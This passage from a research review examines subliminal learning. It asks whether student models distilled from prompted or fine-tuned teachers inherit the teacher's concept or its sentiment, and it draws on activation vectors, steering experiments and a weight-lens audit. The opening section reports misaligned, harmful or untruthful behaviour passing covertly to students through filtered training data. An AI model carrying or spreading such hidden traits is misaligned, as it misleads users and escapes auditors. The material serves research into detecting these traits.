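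That study concerns misalignment, here meaning a tendency to give harmful or untruthful answers. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on bad responses in one area, such as medical advice, then trained students on the teachers' responses to harmless requests after filtering out misaligned text. The original Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned but coherent answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers did so 83.3% of the time. The rate was 57.6% for students trained on sampled text and 71.5% for those trained on full probabilities. In a third method, students wrote their own responses and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token, which led to a rate of 67.2%.

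Full probabilities can therefore transfer more of a teacher's behaviour. Askin and colleagues found that they also let a well-behaved teacher correct a misaligned student, even when the training text was misaligned. This resembles sentiment reversal, since changing the teacher reversed the effect. But the study did not test love or hatred of a named thing, and its requests were in ordinary language. When the training material was mathematics problems, full probabilities produced only 31.8% misaligned answers, compared with 25.6% for sampled text. The study makes sentiment transfer plausible but does not demonstrate it.

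*Beyond Owls* (2026) gives another reason to test transfer through probabilities separately from transfer through sampled text. Its teacher learned a numerical prediction task, then continued lists of words unrelated to that task. Students learned the task when they trained on the teacher's probabilities, but not when they trained on its sampled text. If something fails to transfer through sampled text, that is therefore poor evidence about whether it would transfer through full probabilities.

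A teacher's full probabilities can directly reveal its trait. An owl-loving teacher may give "owl" an unusually high probability in the middle of a number sequence, even if it never writes the word. Tang and colleagues tested how much this matters with a teacher that favoured bears. They trained a small student on the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each point. When they excluded 43 animal-name tokens from the calculation, transfer fell drastically but remained higher than in a control.

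The probabilities of a teacher that hates an animal might also expose words such as "hate" and "disgusting". Researchers who reverse the teacher's sentiment and use full probabilities would therefore need to train one set of students on every token and another with animal names and evaluative words removed. If students acquired opposite preferences only in the first set, they would be learning the sentiment from those words.

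## What activations and weights show about concept and sentiment

A student's answers may not reveal a dislike, for example when the original model almost never gave the answer that would show it. Researchers can also examine the student's activations as it processes a text and the weights that fine-tuning changed. Both show clearly that students acquire the teacher's concept. The evidence about sentiment is harder to interpret, because the weights seem to contain a hatred that some answers do not show.

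### The direction a student learns

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Blank and colleagues measured how a trait changes these numbers. They gave the original model the same number requests under two system prompts, one about loving cats and one neutral, and averaged the difference:

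v_teacher = average over requests x of [ h(cat prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x) ]

Here h is the residual stream at the marker that opens the model's reply. For the student, they used the neutral prompt both times and compared the fine-tuned model with the original:

v_student = average over requests x of [ h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_original(neutral prompt, x) ]

The teacher vector represents the effect of the prompt, and the student vector the effect of training. If the student has learned to imitate a model with the cat prompt, the two should point the same way. Cosine similarity measures this, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The student's similarity rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps, while that of a control student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers stayed near 0.1.

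Two vectors can point the same way without either causing the answers, so Blank and colleagues tested whether each vector was necessary and sufficient for the effect.

| Vector | Is it sufficient? | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher vector | They added it to the original model, without the cat prompt, while the model wrote numbers. Students trained on these numbers named cats significantly more often than the original model did. | They removed it from the teacher while the teacher wrote numbers under the cat prompt. Almost none of the effect on students remained. |
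| Student vector | They added it to the original model, without any fine-tuning. The model named cats significantly more often. | They reset the student's activations along this direction to the original model's values. More than half of the effect disappeared. |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the student vector did not reproduce the full effect of fine-tuning. In another test, adding the teacher vector at the reply marker made the teacher's numbers easier to predict, but the improvement was only about 32% of that produced by the cat prompt.

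The vectors also help explain why some animals transfer and others do not. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues steered the original model with the teacher vector and recorded how often it named the animal. They separately trained a student on the teacher's numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the steered model's rate of naming the animal had a correlation of 0.752 with the student's rate. Steering never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not acquire those traits. Steering worked well for peacocks, but students acquired that trait only after ten passes through the data instead of two. Zhao and Zhong found that steering with a teacher's vector also partly predicts which other answers become more likely, such as "green" with an emerald teacher.

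This correlation does not show whether the vector works through salience or preference. Blank and colleagues limited how often the steered model could name the animal in answer to negative questions, but that rate could rise from a very low starting point and still stay within the limit.

### A vector with several ingredients

The cat prompt combines love of cats with constant thoughts about them, so subtracting the neutral prompt's activations from those of the cat prompt gives a vector that mixes the concept of cats, positive sentiment and whatever else the instructions change. A student that had learned only the concept would still resemble its teacher.

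Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, use a similar contrast between biased and neutral prompts, but measure it with response probabilities instead of activations. They penalised student models for moving too far along this direction during training. The penalty reduced the share of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% in one experiment, and also reduced the transfer of animal preferences in Qwen. The direction clearly matters, but the penalty applies to all its components together, so these results can't show which component was responsible.

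Amjith and colleagues compared the directions of six teachers that loved owls, cats, eagles, crimson, teal or purple. The cosine similarities were 0.88 to 0.98, so most of each direction was not specific to the animal or colour. A student moved about 26% of the way along its teacher's direction. To see whether students had also learned anything specific, they subtracted the animal average from each animal vector and the colour average from each colour vector. What remained of each student's vector was still closest to what remained of its own teacher's. Blank and colleagues found a similar match after subtracting the average across the traits they studied.

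All six teachers loved their trait, so if love changes the activations in the same way for owls, cats and eagles, subtracting the average also removes that change. The remaining match is therefore good evidence that the student learned its teacher's concept, but almost no evidence that it learned to love that concept.

Hadley and Gultepe used a vector for the topic alone. They asked the original model "Tell me about {animal}" for 55 animals and subtracted the average from each animal's activations. When they steered a teacher with the cat vector, its student's activations shifted in the same direction, with a sharp peak at the layer where they applied the vector. A prompted teacher's student showed no such peak, although that student named cats at least as readily as the steered teacher's student did.

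This seems to contradict Blank and colleagues. The choice of vector may explain part of the difference, because a student that imitates a model obsessed with cats would not necessarily resemble a model that is about to describe cats. The two studies also used different models and measured different positions in the text. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a steering vector directly on the numbers from prompted teachers, and it did not work. The choice of topic vector would not explain that failure. Whether one vector can carry a prompted teacher's trait may therefore depend on the model.

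They also identified the words that the students' changes made more likely. These were mostly forms of the animal's name for students of steered teachers, but many were unrelated to the animal for students of prompted teachers. The Gemma cat student's list included "adorable", which could be a trace of affection, but the dog student's list included "loneliness" and "infants", so a single suggestive word is weak evidence of affection.

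Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors, which have no recognisable meaning. Students showed no trait but still learned those vectors from the numbers. If students copy whatever direction their teacher's activations moved in, there is no obvious reason they would copy the concept but not the sentiment.

### Separating concept from sentiment

Researchers could separate the ingredients by also computing a vector for a teacher that hates the same thing. This is a proposal, not a published result. Suppose that the loving and hating prompts have the same structure, and that hatred changes the activations in the opposite way to love:

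v_love = concept + sentiment

v_hate = concept − sentiment

Half the sum of the two vectors is then the concept vector, and half their difference is the sentiment vector. The concept vector still includes the effect of sentences that both prompts share, such as "You think about owls all the time". The sentiment vector may also reflect a general warmth or hostility unrelated to owls. Comparing owls with a second animal can separate these effects. Let LO and HO be the vectors for loving and hating owls, and LE and HE those for eagles.

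| Ingredient | Calculation | Expected effect of adding it to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Owls instead of eagles | ¼ (LO + HO − LE − HE) | "Owl" becomes more likely both as a favourite and as a least favourite |
| General tone | ¼ (LO − HO + LE − HE) | The model writes more warmly about everything, with no lean towards owls or eagles |
| Sentiment about owls in particular | ¼ (LO − HO − LE + HE) | "Owl" becomes more likely as a favourite and less likely as a least favourite |

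The researchers could then measure how far each student had moved along each of these directions. The method assumes that concept and sentiment add linearly and that love and hatred are equally strong. If hatred has a larger effect on the activations, some of it will remain in the concept direction. The researchers could check for this with a prompt that only tells the teacher to think about owls, because its vector should contain the concept and little sentiment.

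Subtracting negative from positive has a precedent in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026). Berg and Kaiser took the average activations for short passages about good states, such as contentment, and subtracted those for bad states, such as dread. They then removed the ten main directions in which activations for neutral passages vary. To test the resulting vector, they had models write, without steering, about two "zones" with meaningless names, visiting each zone six times. They then had the models process the same text again, adding the vector only during the turns about one zone, and switched it off before asking which zone the model would continue in.

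The words were identical in every condition, but models were more likely to choose the zone when the added vector was more positive. The effect was robust in five of the seven models, and random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. If steering had only made the zone more noticeable, positive and negative doses should have had similar effects. The vector therefore behaves like an evaluation, at least in this task, and its effect applied to the zone whose text the models were processing at the time.

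### How far unrelated pictures shift

Amjith and colleagues also measured what happens when a student processes pictures that have nothing to do with its trait. They first found a direction for each trait in the original model. For owls, this was the average activation for photographs of owls minus the average for photographs of other animals. They call this difference d, and its length ‖d‖ is the distance between the two averages. They then showed the student and the original model 160 unrelated images, such as scenes and clouds, and calculated:

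image shift = [ (average activation in the student − average activation in the original model) · d/‖d‖ ] / ‖d‖

The dot product gives how far the images have moved towards owls. Dividing by ‖d‖ expresses this as a fraction of the distance between real owl photographs and photographs of other animals. A shift of 100% would mean that a picture of a cloud had moved that full distance towards owls.

Of 56 students, 53 shifted towards their trait. The 30 animal and colour students shifted by an average of 5.44%, compared with −0.08% for students of a teacher without a trait. The shift was only 0.81% when the training data had 10,000 number sequences instead of 100,000. The teachers shifted further than the students. With the loving prompt, the original model moved unrelated images 22.7% of the way towards its animal, averaged over the three animals.

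For owls and crimson, the researchers repeated the measurement with students of teachers that loved the trait, only thought about it, or hated it. The shift was similar for all three, so a teacher's hatred does not prevent its student from acquiring the concept and does not seem to weaken it much.

This is not evidence that hatred fails to transfer, because the direction d comes from photographs of owls and other animals, none of which expresses love or hatred of owls. A student that had come to hate owls could shift as far along d as one that loved them. Looking for sentiment in the same activations would require a direction such as the one Berg and Kaiser built.

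The result does help explain why students of loving teachers named crimson as their favourite far more often than students of hating teachers did. The similar image shifts make it less likely that hating teachers pass on the colour less strongly, although these shifts come from only three students per teacher. Some transferred dislike of crimson is therefore a better explanation.

Much of the image shift comes from one constant vector. Amjith and colleagues averaged the student's change over text tokens and added that average to every token in the original model, which produced 211% of the student's image shift. With the altered model in the image generator, cat images rose by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the cat students. A cat student therefore leans towards cats even when it is processing a cloud. This is closer to chronic accessibility than to an attitude in Fazio's sense,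 which comes to mind when a person encounters its object.

### Reading the trait from the weights

The activations depend on what the model is processing. Amjith and colleagues also developed a method, the weight lens, that examines the student's weight changes without running the student at all. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a list of candidate words, such as 12,688 English words from the model's vocabulary.
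2. Find a direction for each word. The original model processes four short phrases that end in the word, such as "This is a cat". The researchers average its activations at the last token, subtract the average for the other candidates and scale the result to length one.
3. Take the LoRA update, ΔW, of every matrix that writes to the residual stream in nine of the later layers. For each matrix, calculate how strongly the update can write along the word's direction.
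4. Square these amounts, add them up and rank the words by their totals.

In symbols, the score of a word w with direction τ is:

s(w) = sum over matrices m of ‖τᵀ ΔW_m‖²

For an input vector u, the update adds ΔW_m u to the matrix's output, and the component of this addition along the word's direction is τᵀ ΔW_m u. The score is therefore large if the update would write along that direction for many inputs, or very strongly for a few. Squaring removes the sign, so the score is the same whether the update writes towards "owl" or away from it.

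The lens works very well for students of loving teachers. It ranked the trait first among the 12,688 words for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the other six, the top word was close in meaning, with "kitten" first for the cat students and "turquoise" for one of the teal students. On a list of 30 animals or colours, the lens ranked the right one first for 25 students. The gain in log-probability had picked out the trait for only 5.

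Amjith and colleagues then applied the lens to 19 students whose teachers hated owls, crimson or cats, and 19 whose teachers loved the same things.

| Result | Students of loving teachers | Students of hating teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Trait among the top three words, using nine layers | 19 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| "Disgusting" in first place, using all 36 layers | None of the 30 main students | 19 of 19 |
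| Own phrase ("love owl" or "hate owl") first among 90 candidates | 12 of 19 | 11 of 19 |

With nine layers, the highest-scoring words for students of hating teachers were negative ones such as "coward" and "stressful", and the trait had a median rank of 1,033. In the version with all 36 layers, the researchers divided each matrix's contribution by its average over all candidates, so that no single matrix could dominate the score. "Disgusting" came first for every student of a hating teacher, but for none of ten students whose teacher had no trait. It also did not come first for any student of a loving teacher. Because the score ignores the sign, "disgusting" should have scored highly for those students too if love were simply the reverse of hatred along one line.

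The trait was still present in these students, but many negative words scored higher. Amjith and colleagues removed the direction of the top word from all the other words' directions, ranked the words again, and repeated this for 20 words. The trait was among those 20 words for 10 of the 19 students, and among the first two for eight of them. For one student of an owl-hating teacher, removing "disgusting" moved "owl" from 62nd place to first.

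Another test added phrases to the single words. Its 90 candidates were 30 animals or colours, each listed alone, with "love" before it, and with "hate" before it. For 18 of the 19 students whose teachers hated an animal or colour, the "hate" phrase for it ranked above both the "love" phrase and the word alone. An auditor with this list of candidates could usually tell from the weights that the teacher had hated something, and often what it was.

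However, the 19 students come from only three hating prompts (eight owl, eight crimson and three cat). The result is very consistent across training runs, but it could differ for a teacher that hates something else, such as spiders or a politician.

### Hatred in the weights, cats in the answers

These findings are hard to reconcile with the students' answers. Students of the cat-hating teacher named cats as an animal they love almost as often as students of the cat-loving teacher did. Students also became more likely to name owls and crimson as favourites, even when the teacher hated them. If hatred is so easy to read in the weights, it should have made these answers less likely.

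One explanation is that students learn a general negative tone that is not tied to the object. "Disgusting" came first whether the teacher was prompted to hate a bird, a pet or a colour. The prompt calls for answers filled with hatred, which could make the teacher hostile about everything. If a student learned this hostility and cats also became more salient to it, it would still name a cat when asked what it loves, because its training would not have connected the hostility to cats.

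A student that adds the same vector to every token may not connect the sentiment in it with the concept. If the vector mixes "cat" and "disgusting", nothing in the sum shows that the disgust is about cats. Berg and Kaiser's models did connect a positive or negative vector with one zone, but that vector was present only while the models processed text about that zone. A constant vector is present for every topic, so it doesn't give a model that contrast.

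The phrase results do not establish an attitude towards owls, because the direction for "hate owl" probably overlaps with a direction for owls and with one for hatred in general. An update that contained both separately could score highly on the phrase. General hostility would also make "hate owl" score higher than "love owl".

A teacher that hates owls and loves eagles would be a better test. Its prompt contains both sentiments, so a general tone should favour neither animal. If the student's weights connect each sentiment with its object, "hate owl" should rank above "hate eagle", and "love eagle" above "love owl". Researchers could also ask students of owl-hating teachers to write about bread or the weather. If the students were as hostile about these as about owls, they would have learned a general hostile tone rather than an attitude towards owls.

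The dislike may instead be attached to the object, with salience having a larger effect. The image shifts already support this explanation for crimson. General hostility explains the crimson results less easily, unless a hostile model also prefers other colours, such as black. For cats, the two teachers' students gave such similar answers that any attached dislike must have been weak or confined to some students. One of the three students of the cat-hating teacher often named cats as an animal it hates, so it would be useful to compare its weights with those of the other two.

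The lens may also pick up changes that the questions never activate. Its score covers every input that a matrix could receive, but a question about a favourite animal produces only a few of those inputs. An update could push activations strongly towards "disgusting" when the student is continuing a list of numbers, and hardly at all when someone asks about animals. To check this, researchers could run the student on the favourite-animal question and measure how far its activations move towards "disgusting".

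One-word answers to these questions can show little about sentiment. "Disgusting" is not an animal, so a student can't answer "What animal do you love?" with it, and making the word more likely does not change the choice between a cat and a dog. Asking for a paragraph about cats would be a more sensitive test. If the student described cats as disgusting but still named cats as its favourite animal, the one-word answer would be poor evidence of what it had learned.

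These explanations are compatible, and different traits may need different ones. The evidence on cats best fits a salient concept with a negative tone loosely attached to it. For crimson, some dislike of the colour itself seems likely.

### What a readable direction proves about behaviour

Researchers can find information in a model's activations or weights even if it doesn't affect the model's behaviour. For example, in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained a linear probe to predict, from a language model's internal states, which of two replies to the same request a person had preferred. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations. It was right on 61.5% of 8,000 new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

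The preference in this study belongs to the human raters. The model never chose between the replies, and the result gives no reason to think it would make the same choices. Similarly, "disgusting" in a student's weights may be a trace of its teacher's hatred even if the student does not share it.

Kirin's study also shows that a flawed test can produce high accuracy. An earlier version reported accuracies of 95.2% and 84.5%, which Kirin has since withdrawn. The 95.2% came from a more complex classifier that had learned to favour whichever reply came first, in a test where the preferred reply always came first. When Kirin repeated the test, accuracy was 94.9% in that order and 19.2% in the reverse order. The 84.5% came from a linear probe whose test examples included mirror images of its training examples.

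*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* sets a stricter standard for calling a direction evaluative. The direction must predict the model's choices, change when the model's preferences change, and alter those choices when researchers add it to the activations. The study describes a direction in Gemma-3-27B that meets all three conditions. The researchers had the model choose between thousands of pairs of tasks, fitted a utility scale to the choices, and trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility. On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities.

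To change what the model liked, they added instructions such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese". Each mentions cheese once, so both should make it about equally salient. The probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose and fell with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95 across the topics they tried. They also added the direction to the model's activations on the words of one task and subtracted it from those on the words of the other. As the steering went from strongly negative to strongly positive, the model's rate of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

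Even this evidence has gaps. The same method produced no comparable steering effect in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. A probe trained on that model's ordinary behaviour failed almost completely on a version fine-tuned to act as a sadist, so an auditor could not assume that a direction found in the original model still works in a fine-tuned student. The researchers also say their checks do not rule out every explanation based on a task's salience in context. Applying the same steering while asking the model which task it would rather avoid would help to rule out such explanations.

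By this standard, the evidence that a concept transferred is much stronger than the evidence that a sentiment did. Adding a student's vector to the original model makes it name the animal, and removing the vector weakens the effect. Amjith and colleagues subtracted the constant vector while animal students looked at ambiguous pictures, and this removed 40% of the students' tendency to see their own animal. They have shown only that sentiment can be read from the weights.

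The corresponding experiment for sentiment would remove "disgusting" from the student's weights and ask the questions again. For each matrix, the researcher would replace the update ΔW with:

ΔW − τ τᵀ ΔW

Here τ is the direction for "disgusting", and the same step could remove related words such as "disgusted". If a dislike of crimson makes students of the crimson-hating teacher name it as their favourite less often, they should name it more often after the removal. If their writing becomes less hostile but their favourite colours stay the same, the weights encoded a generally hostile tone rather than a dislike of crimson.
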